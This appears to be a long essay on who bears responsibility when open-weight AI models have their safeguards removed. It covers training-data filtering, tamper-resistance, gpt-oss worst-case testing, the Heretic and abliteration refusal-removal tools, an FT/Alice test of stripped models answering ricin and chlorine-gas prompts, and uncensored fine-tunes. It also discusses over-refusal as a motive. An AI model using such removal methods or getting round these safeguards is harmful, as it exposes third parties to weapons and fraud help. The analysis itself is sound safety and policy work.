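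In the model supply chain, the fine-tuner is most like a workshop that removes the locks from guns, because he alters the product and offers it to others. A repackager is like a factory that copies the altered gun in more convenient sizes, and the publisher of a removal technique is like someone who publishes instructions for taking off the lock. The hub is like the owner of a market where people give the guns away. A hosting provider is more like a shooting range that lends them out, since its staff can watch the customers and take a gun back.

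A gun dealer chooses what to sell and can check who is buying, but no single party in the open-model supply chain does both. A fine-tuner chooses what to publish but usually doesn't learn who downloads it unless someone has gated the model. The hub can require gating, but it did not choose to make the model. If each leaves the checking to the other, nobody does it. A fine-tuner who knows that nobody will check therefore has a strong reason not to publish a model that would be safe only with trusted users.

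## What the original developer owes

The original developer acts before anyone else in the chain, and only the developer can decide what a model initially learns. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which records the conclusions of a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, gives developers the main responsibility for filtering training data, testing for misuse, writing a licence and guiding the people who build on a model. Most of these duties come before release, and a precaution does little good if the first person to modify the model can undo it.

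### Filtering the training data

Removing refusals makes a model answer requests it used to refuse, but doesn't give it new knowledge. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training text, that safeguard remains after ordinary refusal removal.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded any document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. In another filter, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The checking took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

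The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped many questions from the standard test because a model could do well without knowing the subject; always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. In a harder version that never showed the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

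To simulate an attack, the researchers retrained the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, which is the basis for the UK AI Security Institute's claim of a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added later. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters because most people who fine-tune models don't intend to remove safeguards.

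These results are the best evidence that a developer can build in a lasting safeguard, but a determined attacker can still defeat it cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. One attack takes nearly ten hours on a single specialist chip, which rents for about $5 an hour. In their own experiments, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict how proteins behave, and restoring the largest model's performance cost at most about $80.

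Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data. The viral proteins came from a public database, but text about biological threats may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop a novice who can follow a retraining tutorial but has no expert material, though it would do much less to stop a trained virologist with many papers on hand.

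A filtered model can also use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, so a search tool could make up for some of the missing knowledge. This weakness also makes filtering less of a burden on legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher, for example, can supply her own papers.

Filtering has to be thorough to work. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss. Its researchers then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. To meet this duty, a developer therefore has to check that the model lacks the knowledge, not just announce that it filtered something.

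A developer that trains a capable model from scratch has little excuse for not filtering information about biological weapons out of the training data, because filtering costs so little. The duty is less clear for hacking, because a filter that removed the knowledge needed to attack computers could easily remove the knowledge needed to defend them too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that the two are closely intertwined.

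### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to train a model so that later retraining does not restore dangerous abilities. Inventors of such methods often report that the protection withstands thousands of examples of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps of retraining. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

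Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by starting earlier. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With their largest model, at about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to undo the protection, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

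That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 20 novels. The protected model also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model as large as the leading ones.

A developer can't have a duty to do something nobody knows how to do, so it is not to blame for failing to make a tamper-proof model. It should still use the best available method for resisting tampering if the burden is reasonable, and should not call a safeguard durable until outsiders have tried to break it. An exaggerated claim could persuade a model hub or a government to relax its own precautions.

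### Testing a deliberately modified copy

A developer that cannot prevent others from modifying its model can at least find out what those modifications would produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers, treats this as necessary for judging the worst that an open-weight model could do.

The most detailed public example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI made a copy of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking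 puzzles.

Testing only the original model would have given misleading biology results. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the original scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy beat the score OpenAI used to represent human experts. The modified copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the modified copy with o3, a closed model that it had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two did about equally well.

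The researchers also compared the copy with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found it was generally the most capable in biology, although often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the modified copies did not reach the High level, and the company released the weights.

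OpenAI did not retrain the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Other weaknesses may have made it look safer. The researchers had fairly little specialist data and accept that restoring the filtered documents might have made the copy more capable. OpenAI also chose most of the tests and judged the results for a model it wanted to release. Independent audits with full access to the weights would be more convincing, and the UK AI Security Institute rates such audits, along with filtering, among the most important precautions.

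Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one with published tests of this kind. Other companies may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't check unreported results.

Some developers could not afford everything OpenAI did, but a basic version is much cheaper. The developer removes the model's refusals and repeats whatever safety tests it has already run. A company that publishes a capable model without trying this has chosen not to find out what it is giving people.

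### Releasing in stages

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so in a staged release it delays that step. The developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected researchers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its model has a dangerous ability that its tests missed, and that three months of supervised use would reveal such an ability half the time. Waiting would reduce the chance of publishing a dangerous model from 4% to 2%. But everyone else would have to wait three months, including a hospital that needs a model it can run itself because it can't send patients' records to an outside company. The delay would be excessive for a small model that writes stories, but reasonable for one of the most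 capable open models.

Staged release lets the developer learn more before the weights are public, and it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model can find. A developer that has promised to publish on a fixed date, whatever happens, gets only the second benefit. Staging does not protect against modification once the weights are public.

A single approved user can republish gated weights, so gating makes the most sense when access is limited to a few dozen researchers whom the developer knows and can hold to an agreement.

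### Licence terms

A licence can forbid particular uses, such as weapons development or fraud. It is easy to add and, unlike a model's refusals, cannot be removed by editing the weights, but it does not stop anyone willing to break it.

According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta's Llama models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this. If the allegation is true, Meta had no technical means to switch off the copies, and a company can hardly expect to enforce a contract against a foreign army.

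Licences have more influence over a business with customers and assets, such as a hosting provider that sells access to a derivative. They can also give a model hub a clear reason to remove an upload. But Tse and colleagues point out that uploaded derivatives do not reliably keep the original model's restrictions. A later user may never see the original terms.

A developer can't pass all the blame to users by forbidding misuse. If a homeowner puts up a "no swimming" sign but leaves the gate to his pool open, the sign shows that he knew someone might get in. A licence that bans weapons development is evidence that the developer foresaw that use. The terms count as a real precaution only if the developer tries to enforce them where it can, for example when a well-known business openly breaks them.

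### Watching derivatives

After release, a developer can search model hubs for derivatives, test the popular ones and give people a way to report misuse. At a large company, one or two employees could do much of this. This monitoring would miss every copy that people modify and use in private, but those copies don't spread to thousands of strangers.

Some derivatives have misleading names, so developers may need technical ways to recognise them. One is to hide an identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current marks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. This takes little computation for a single pair, but checking all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprints,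 which help detectives even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them.

Monitoring derivatives is useful only if the developer acts on what it finds. The developer can report a dangerous derivative to the hub, warn likely victims and stop offering the original weights. When Casper and colleagues were writing, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, so withdrawing a model that popular could slow its spread considerably.

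### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai published a framework that combines many of these duties. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after precautions:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards.
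- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red:** The risk is unacceptable, so the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

The framework judges a model by what a well-resourced person could extract from it, not by how it behaves at release. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users benefit from the other groups' work because those groups can republish their modified models.

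This rule can change the verdict on a model. For example, a model might refuse 99% of dangerous biology requests but greatly help a novice if its refusals were removed. A test of the original might put it in the green zone, but the framework would put it in yellow or red. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed models with the same abilities.

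The boundaries between the zones are vague. Under the framework, developers classify their own models by making a "holistic judgment" about how people will use the model, who might attack with it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Two companies could reasonably put the same model in different zones.

Even so, the framework calls for much more than Z.ai used to report. Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of precaution in the documentation for GLM-4.5, the company's 2025 model, and found none of them.

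Tse and colleagues admit that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and they leave the question open. Z.ai has an obvious interest in leaving it open, since Z.ai itself might be responsible. But people can agree on what a developer should do without first agreeing on who is to blame.

### Would these duties concentrate AI in a few companies?

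If only the richest companies could afford to publish weights responsibly, most open models might disappear. Those companies also tend to earn the most from keeping their weights private. According to Tse and colleagues, outsiders could then no longer examine a model's weights to check its developer's claims, organisations could not keep sensitive data on their own machines while using a model, and speakers of neglected languages would find it harder to adapt a model to their needs. Countries without a leading AI company would also depend more on those that have one.

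The objection that these duties would drive out small developers is more convincing for testing than for filtering. The cost of filtering scales with the size of the project. If it takes 1% of the training budget, it costs $50,000 for a $5 million model and $5 million for a $500 million model. The cost of testing is closer to fixed. A $1 million test would add 20% to the smaller budget but only 0.2% to the larger one, so a strict testing duty could drive out small developers.

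Tse and colleagues would exempt most small laboratories from their framework, which applies only to models close to the most capable that exist. They recommend lighter measures for releases well below that level. Government institutes already test some open models, and if a small laboratory's model is close to that level, they could test it before release.

When a developer has a duty to withhold a model because it is too dangerous, the benefits of releasing it are lost, and no subsidy would prevent that. Casper and colleagues also accept that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. But the case for openness in general is stronger than the case for any particular release. A clinic that wants to summarise its records privately can usually use last year's open model, and doesn't need the first one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Releasing that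 model would also put at risk many people who would get nothing from it and never agreed to it.

The objection would be much stronger if developers had to withhold every model that someone might misuse, because they could then release almost none. But it is a weak reason to skip a filter that takes up 1% of the budget.

### Blame after every reasonable precaution

Suppose a developer filters its training data, lets outsiders test a modified copy, releases the model in stages and has good evidence that it adds little to the existing danger. A year later, a chemist retrains the model on his private data and uses it to help him poison several people.

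The developer contributed to the poisoning and knew that something like it could happen. It could have avoided contributing only by not publishing the model. If the expected benefits justified the small additional risk, publishing was the right decision and the developer is not to blame, despite the bad outcome.

A victim's family might object that the developer had no right to risk their relative's life for other people's benefit. That complaint has some force even if the risk was reasonable, but it supports a duty to help more than it supports blame. Suppose a farmer keeps a bull behind a strong fence, and a trespasser cuts the fence and the bull injures a neighbour. The farmer has done nothing wrong, but he should help catch the bull, and it would be shabby of him to act as if the injury concerned him no more than it would a stranger. He chose to keep the animal, profits from it and knows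 best how to handle it.

Even a developer that is not at fault should tell investigators what it knows about the model, warn others about the weakness that allowed someone to remove the safeguards, and consider withdrawing the weights. A company that earned a lot from the release also has a good reason to contribute to compensation, much as the law makes a baker pay for injuries from glass in her bread even if she was not careless. A hobbyist who earned nothing may owe only information and cooperation. Neither could be expected to compensate every victim of fraud committed with a derivative of the model.

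This defence covers only the harms that the developer's precautions and reasoning addressed. Filtering out virology does not prevent fraud, so the developer still has to show that the model added little to the risk of fraud or that its benefits justified that risk. A developer that tests a modified copy, discovers a serious danger and publishes anyway has a much weaker defence, because it can no longer say that it didn't know.

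A developer that was justified in releasing a model can still become blameworthy later, for example if it learns that a popular derivative gives unusually good instructions for making a poison and warns nobody because the news would be embarrassing.

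## Researchers and toolmakers who publish ways to remove refusals

A small developer that wants to test its model without refusals will probably use a published technique, and so will a fraudster. Whether someone was justified in publishing a technique depends partly on what they published.

Suppose an engineer finds a weak part in a popular bicycle lock. She can announce that the lock is weak, publish instructions for opening it, or give away a gadget that opens it in seconds. The announcement is enough to warn cyclists and embarrass the manufacturer. The instructions let other engineers check her claim, but they also let a thief with a workshop open the lock. The gadget lets anyone steal a bicycle, and cyclists learn little more from it than from the announcement.

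People who study refusals can publish a finding, instructions for removing refusals, or a tool that removes them automatically. Findings and instructions are hard to separate, because a scientific paper has to describe its method well enough for others to repeat it. Releasing a tool is a separate decision, usually made later, and it needs its own justification.

### The 2024 refusal paper

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals depended on a simple internal feature in all 13 of the open models studied. It also gave instructions for switching the refusals off.

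Arditi and colleagues accepted in their paper that their method for removing refusals "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open models, since people already knew that fine-tuning could remove safeguards. The method cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights, compared with just under $200 for an earlier effort to remove Llama 2's safeguards by fine-tuning.

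Saving $195 makes no difference to a criminal gang. It matters more to curious people with little money or patience, but they did not need the technique either, because one skilled volunteer could already publish an uncensored model for everyone else. Given what people knew in 2024, this was a good defence of publishing the technique.

This argument is less convincing about future models. According to the paper, the risk of misuse was relatively low at the time but could become significant soon as models improved. The technique may work on those later models too, so its publishers should consider them as well as the models already available. The researchers could reply that this was a reason to publish early, while mistakes still did little harm. They hoped to build agreement about the limits of existing safeguards before governments and companies came to rely on them.

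Several other teams were already studying closely related questions, so withholding the paper would probably only have delayed the discovery. The researchers weighed the risk openly and had good evidence that their paper added little to it. They deserve little or no blame for what people later built on their work, though it is reasonable to expect them to help developers who want to defend against it.

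### Whether exposure leads to better safeguards

Companies that use open models have learned from this research. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) advises businesses to stop treating a model's training as a reliable barrier and to add protections such as identity checks, monitoring and output filters. Following this advice makes a bank safer, but it doesn't protect a pensioner from a fraudster who uses a model on his own computer.

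Published attacks also expose exaggerated claims, such as those made for tamper-resistant training, before a government relies on them. There is less evidence that publication has improved the safeguards in models people download. Clubic's March 2026 article *Ce petit outil open source peut rendre une IA totalement sans filtre* mentions a published defence against abliteration that trains models to refuse more thoroughly. No major provider had adopted it. That is mainly the providers' failing, but someone who justifies publishing an attack on the grounds that it will lead to better defences should ask whether anyone is likely to build them.

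Clubic reports mainly on a tool that removes refusals automatically, made by a developer who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. When people run the tool on Hugging Face, it records by default which model they modified and how well the modification worked, and adds the results to a shared collection for research. The collection also ranks the methods by how well they defeat each model's protections.

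Data from testing a modified model could help people design better safeguards, but the developer could run the tests and publish the scores while keeping the altered weights private. A developer who also releases the weights needs another reason for doing so.

### Heretic and its author's reasons

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German mathematician and programmer, released Heretic, a tool for removing refusals from models, in November 2025. Until then, according to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the task used to require a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

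Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* quotes the Heretic project's description of its tool as removing "censorship (aka 'safety alignment')". This description puts a refusal to discuss politics in the same category as a refusal to help build a bomb.

Weidmann defended the tool in an NPR interview published by WXXI News. He compared AI models to search engines and said criminals use them because they are tools, which people can use in many ways. This is a reasonable defence of AI models in general, but it doesn't show that a tool is better without its safeguards. Search engines are useful even though they block some material, such as images of child sexual abuse.

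He also objected that a few large companies decide what is acceptable, which he thought created a "stifling intellectual climate". This objection is stronger, because refusals can reflect the preferences of a company or a government, and a novelist or historian may have good reason to resent them. But it supports removing some refusals much better than removing all of them, because a person who uses Heretic to get a poem about Tibetan independence also gets a model that will help with phishing.

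His broadest argument was that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". Powerful companies do have such models. OpenAI, for example, made a copy of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept it private. However, anyone who downloads the ordinary version gets most of what makes a model powerful, such as its ability to write software or analyse documents. Help with a chemical weapon would give a citizen no useful check on a government or a technology company, and the likely victims would be other citizens.

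Weidmann thought it would be wrong for platforms such as Hugging Face to take down abliterated models, so he was also working to keep Heretic available in case they did. This weakened one of the few ways to limit the harm if he was mistaken, which gave him a greater duty to be right.

Nothing suggests that Heretic's developer wanted anyone to commit a crime. But he knew that criminals used models with their refusals removed, and he designed Heretic for people who could not have done the work themselves. He therefore had more to justify than the researchers of 2024, whose main contribution was knowledge. How much blame he deserves depends on how much harm the tool added, which nobody has measured.

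He released version 2.0 in November 2026, with new options to make models less repetitive and less flattering, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*. On 28 November he archived the project. In a farewell message he argued that control over one's own AI would become a matter of freedom of thought, and he left it to Heretic's users to decide how to continue. Police found him dead at his home the next day. He was 41. Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* reports that nobody has confirmed any link between his death and his work.

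### The Financial Times and Alice investigation

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice published tests of models without safeguards. Using Heretic, the newspaper removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, according to The Irish Times's copy of the article. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

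This is strong evidence that removing refusals no longer takes much skill. It is weaker evidence about weapons because the article does not compare the answers with what a person could find in a library, where toxicology references list lethal doses.

Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. His count of models is surprisingly high, since the figures from 10a Labs imply roughly 820 original models made with Heretic by early March. Either production rose sharply in the next two months or he included repackaged copies.

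He later put the number of downloads at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*. Both download figures are his own, and neither shows how many people used the models or what they used them for. Even so, interest went well beyond a small group of researchers.

### How much of the increase Heretic caused

10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic was released and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. These figures alone don't show that the tool caused the whole increase of about 249 a month.

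The timing supports some of this conclusion. The firm found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's total. Other methods still produced about 106 models that month, more than their earlier monthly average, so Heretic was not simply replacing them. The number of accounts publishing uncensored models also rose from about 640 to at least 1,055, or roughly 92 new accounts a month, compared with 29 before. Heretic's users were more likely than people who used fine-tuning to publish a second model.

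But a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the tool. An average over 22 months hides any growth within that period. If production had risen steadily from 60 models a month to 118, the average would have been 89, but the same trend would have produced about 125 a month in the following period. It would then be fairer to compare 338 with 125 than with 89.

Production without Heretic seems to have grown too. Heretic accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people made about 155 models a month by other means, 66 more than before, which is about a quarter of the total increase. The split is uncertain because 10a Labs could not identify the exact tool for many models. New base models or growing public interest may explain the growth in models made without Heretic, and some of Heretic's users would have managed with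 an older method.

The firm's data collection could also exaggerate the increase. It searched Hugging Face in 2026, so it would have missed older models that people had already deleted. A better test would compare model families that Heretic could modify from the start with similar ones that it couldn't. If production jumped only in the first group, the tool would be the most likely explanation. On the present evidence, Heretic probably caused a large part of the increase, though the exact share is unknown.

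More models also don't necessarily mean more harm, because a fraudster needs only one good model. Automating the removal of refusals may help him mainly by saving time, since a copy without refusals can appear within hours of a more capable model's release. New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but growth had sped up months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs connects the faster growth with Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home.

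### What biology and computer security can teach

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem, often 90 days, before publishing. The delay is useful because customers can then install a patch. Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and after 90 days those copies would be just as easy to modify.

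A private warning can still protect the next model. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three months and needs six weeks to add a defence. If a researcher warns the developer and waits three months to publish, the developer has enough time to add it. Publishing immediately may help people attack the new model on its first day. Waiting achieves very little if the developer has no defence to add and doesn't intend to change its plans.

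Alice did not tell Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the Financial Times. This probably made little difference to Google, which already knew about abliteration and could not change the copies of Gemma 3 on other people's computers. A warning to Hugging Face might have been more useful, because it could have examined the most dangerous copies before newspaper readers started looking for them.

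Biologists have sometimes published a discovery without the details that would let others misuse it. In 2013, researchers in California announced what they believed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, a potent poison, but withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did. When nobody can patch a weakness, withholding details until a defence exists works better than withholding them until a fixed deadline, which could pass before people have one.

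Biologists sometimes disagree about when to withhold details. In 2011, two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that the teams' papers leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It reversed that recommendation the following year after seeing revised papers, and journals published both.

Withholding details would work less well for refusal removal than for a long genetic sequence, which nobody can guess, because a capable programmer may rediscover a simple technique from a short description of the result. A lasting defence may also never arrive, so researchers who wait for one might never publish. A biologist usually needs a laboratory, a funder and a journal, any of which can question the work, whereas Weidmann worked independently and could publish without anyone's approval.

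The existing techniques are already public, so withholding them now would achieve almost nothing. Researchers can still choose what to publish about attacks on stronger safeguards. Undoing a filter on biology training data, for example, takes specialist text as well as a method. A researcher could demonstrate the attack on a harmless subject such as ordinary medicine, publish the result and keep any dangerous text private. This would show developers that their safeguard was weak without giving novices the specialist text, the most important thing they would need.

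Toolmakers also have to decide whether to update their tools each time developers release a model the tools can't modify. Whoever takes over Heretic could keep it working on small models that write stories but decline to adapt it to one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Other people could copy the code and adapt it without the maintainers' help, but they would need more skill than Heretic's ordinary users.

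## Fine-tuners who publish modified models

Anyone who doesn't want to run a removal tool can download a model that someone else has already modified. The people who publish these models fall into four groups, which differ in what they know and what they want.

Some fine-tuners remove refusals for general use. They know what they removed and can predict that some users will misuse the result, but they may only want to help novelists, security testers or people who are tired of refusals. Others build a model for a harmful purpose, such as writing phishing emails or making sexual images of real people. They share the aim of the users who do the harm, so they have almost no defence.

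Other fine-tuners weaken a model's safeguards by accident while teaching it something else, such as how to answer hotel guests. They intend no harm and may not know that the safeguards are weaker. Repackagers convert models that other people made, often on request, and may know little more about a model than its name.

It can be hard to tell the first two groups apart. Lin and colleagues distinguish models whose makers removed refusals from models whose makers trained them on harmful material. Training on harmful material suggests a worse purpose, because it can make a model better at harmful tasks as well as less likely to refuse them. It doesn't prove a worse purpose, since a researcher might need such a model to test a filter, though that researcher would seldom need to publish it.

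### The case for uncensored models

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, defended the first group in *Uncensored Models* (2023), an essay that accompanied several models he had published. He also created Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that powers about 30% of the applications in the survey by 10a Labs. The firm attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models at home that lets builders add Dolphin with a single command. Venice.ai commissioned a Dolphin model from Hartford, and 404 Media reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant of undisclosed size.

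One of his arguments is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, which all do what their owners want. This is a good defence of modifying a model and keeping it, but a much weaker defence of publishing it, which hands the model to strangers whose victims have no say. Even in private use, ownership has limits. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and few people think this violates their owners' rights.

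Hartford also appeals to cultural diversity, arguing that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have their own model. Many open models of the time had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, which he thought reflected American popular culture and a progressive political bias. Like Weidmann's complaint that large companies decide what is acceptable, this is a stronger case for changing some refusals than for removing all of them. Removing "bias" is also hard, and one reader asked under the essay how Hartford could identify biased answers without introducing his own bias.

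His argument about excessive refusals has more evidence behind it. A novelist may need a murderer to speak convincingly, and many models refused to help with such scenes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that some avoided unsafe answers but also refused more harmless requests. Security testers similarly complain when a model won't write a fake phishing email for training a client's staff. Hartford adds that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one. That is true of someone who is only curious, but a publisher can't ensure that only such people download the model.

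Finally, Hartford argues that people who want to build their own safeguards need a model without anyone else's. A school or a church could then add its own rules. This is a good reason to supply builders who will add safeguards, but many don't seem to add any. General-purpose uncensored chatbots make up 37% of the applications that 10a Labs found.

Hartford accepts that refusing dangerous requests is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots. But a publisher cannot control where a downloaded model ends up. The survey found 110 applications that mention Telegram, a messaging service where builders offer uncensored models as chatbots to people with no technical knowledge. Hartford's concession therefore counts against publishing a model for everyone without conditions.

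He later published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, a critical reply that he had asked GPT-4 to write. In it, he said both sides had some validity but maintained that his argument was stronger. His argument was certainly stronger in 2023 than it is now. The largest model listed in his essay had 30 billion weights and was far less capable than today's open models, so removing its refusals put fewer people at risk.

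### Political censorship and R1 1776

Removing a behaviour that a developer trained into a model isn't wrong in itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model, R1, that refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and answered a question about Taiwan's independence movement by reciting the Chinese government's position. In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version it had trained to answer such questions. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company used about 300 censored topics and 40,000 prompts.

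In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) offer one way to distinguish this from removing refusals about weapons. They call a refusal "global" if most leading models share it, as with instructions for making explosives, and "local" if it reflects one developer's policies or politics. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three comparison models did not treat as harmful.

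A better way to judge a refusal than counting the developers who agree with it is to ask who would suffer if the model answered. An accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests may embarrass a government, but citizens have a strong claim to know what their government did. Instructions for making a nerve agent, however, threaten people outside the conversation. Agreement among developers is a useful clue, but it doesn't make a refusal right. If every developer had refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, Perplexity would have had an even better reason to publish its model. And the first developer to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request would be right to do so before others followed.

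Political censorship and safety refusals are easy to confuse in practice. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something dangerous and merely had a Chinese setting. A fine-tuner who trained a model to answer everything in the collection would therefore remove safeguards against dangerous requests along with the political censorship.

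Other refusals are hard to classify. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine could come from a nurse, a crime writer or a suicidal teenager. Removing that refusal falls somewhere between what Perplexity did and helping to make a nerve agent. A reasonable compromise might be to train the model to give safety information and a helpline number.

Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776*, the page describing the model, reports tests on more than 1,000 examples of sensitive subjects, as well as tests of mathematics and reasoning, but mentions no test of whether the extra training had weakened refusals of dangerous requests. There may have been little to weaken, since *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the original R1 already gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. But a company that can afford to retrain a model with 671 billion weights can also afford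 to test its refusals.

In the card, Perplexity also promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", which is too strong a claim. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their prompts with answers from the original R1, whose censorship they had bypassed. One AI judge considered the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and another in about 58%. In one answer, R1 1776 said the dissident Qin Yongmin co-wrote Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had only signed. AI judges make mistakes, so these percentages are rough, but they fit the view in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that R1's censorship was not a "thin detachable mask on a neutral core". Perplexity was right to remove the censorship, but it should have made weaker claims about the result.

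### Limiting the model or the audience

R1 1776 suggests a better way to meet a novelist's needs. A fine-tuner could train a model to write violent or erotic scenes between adults and leave its refusals about weapons and fraud alone. This takes more work than removing every refusal, and some users would get around the remaining refusals by asking for a scene in which a chemist explains his recipe. Still, a fine-tuner who removes every refusal because it is easier accepts a risk he could have reduced.

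For a model meant for security testers, limiting who can use it would work better than limiting what it can do. Testers need some abilities that novelists don't, and they usually have an employer or client who can confirm what they do. A fine-tuner can gate the model on Hugging Face and approve only a few dozen known testers. Gating wouldn't work for novelists, because there are too many of them and they can't easily prove that they are writing a novel.

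Suppose three people make the same uncensored model. Anna gives it to 20 security testers she knows. Ben publishes it for anyone, with an accurate description. Carl publishes it too, and recommends it on a forum where people discuss scams. If a fraudster gets hold of each copy, Anna deserves little or no blame, because she chose a useful purpose and took a sensible precaution. Carl deserves nearly as much blame as the fraudster. How much Ben deserves depends on the model. If it is no better than hundreds already available, he has added little danger, but if it is the first uncensored copy of a much more capable model, he needs a far better reason for publishing it than convenience.

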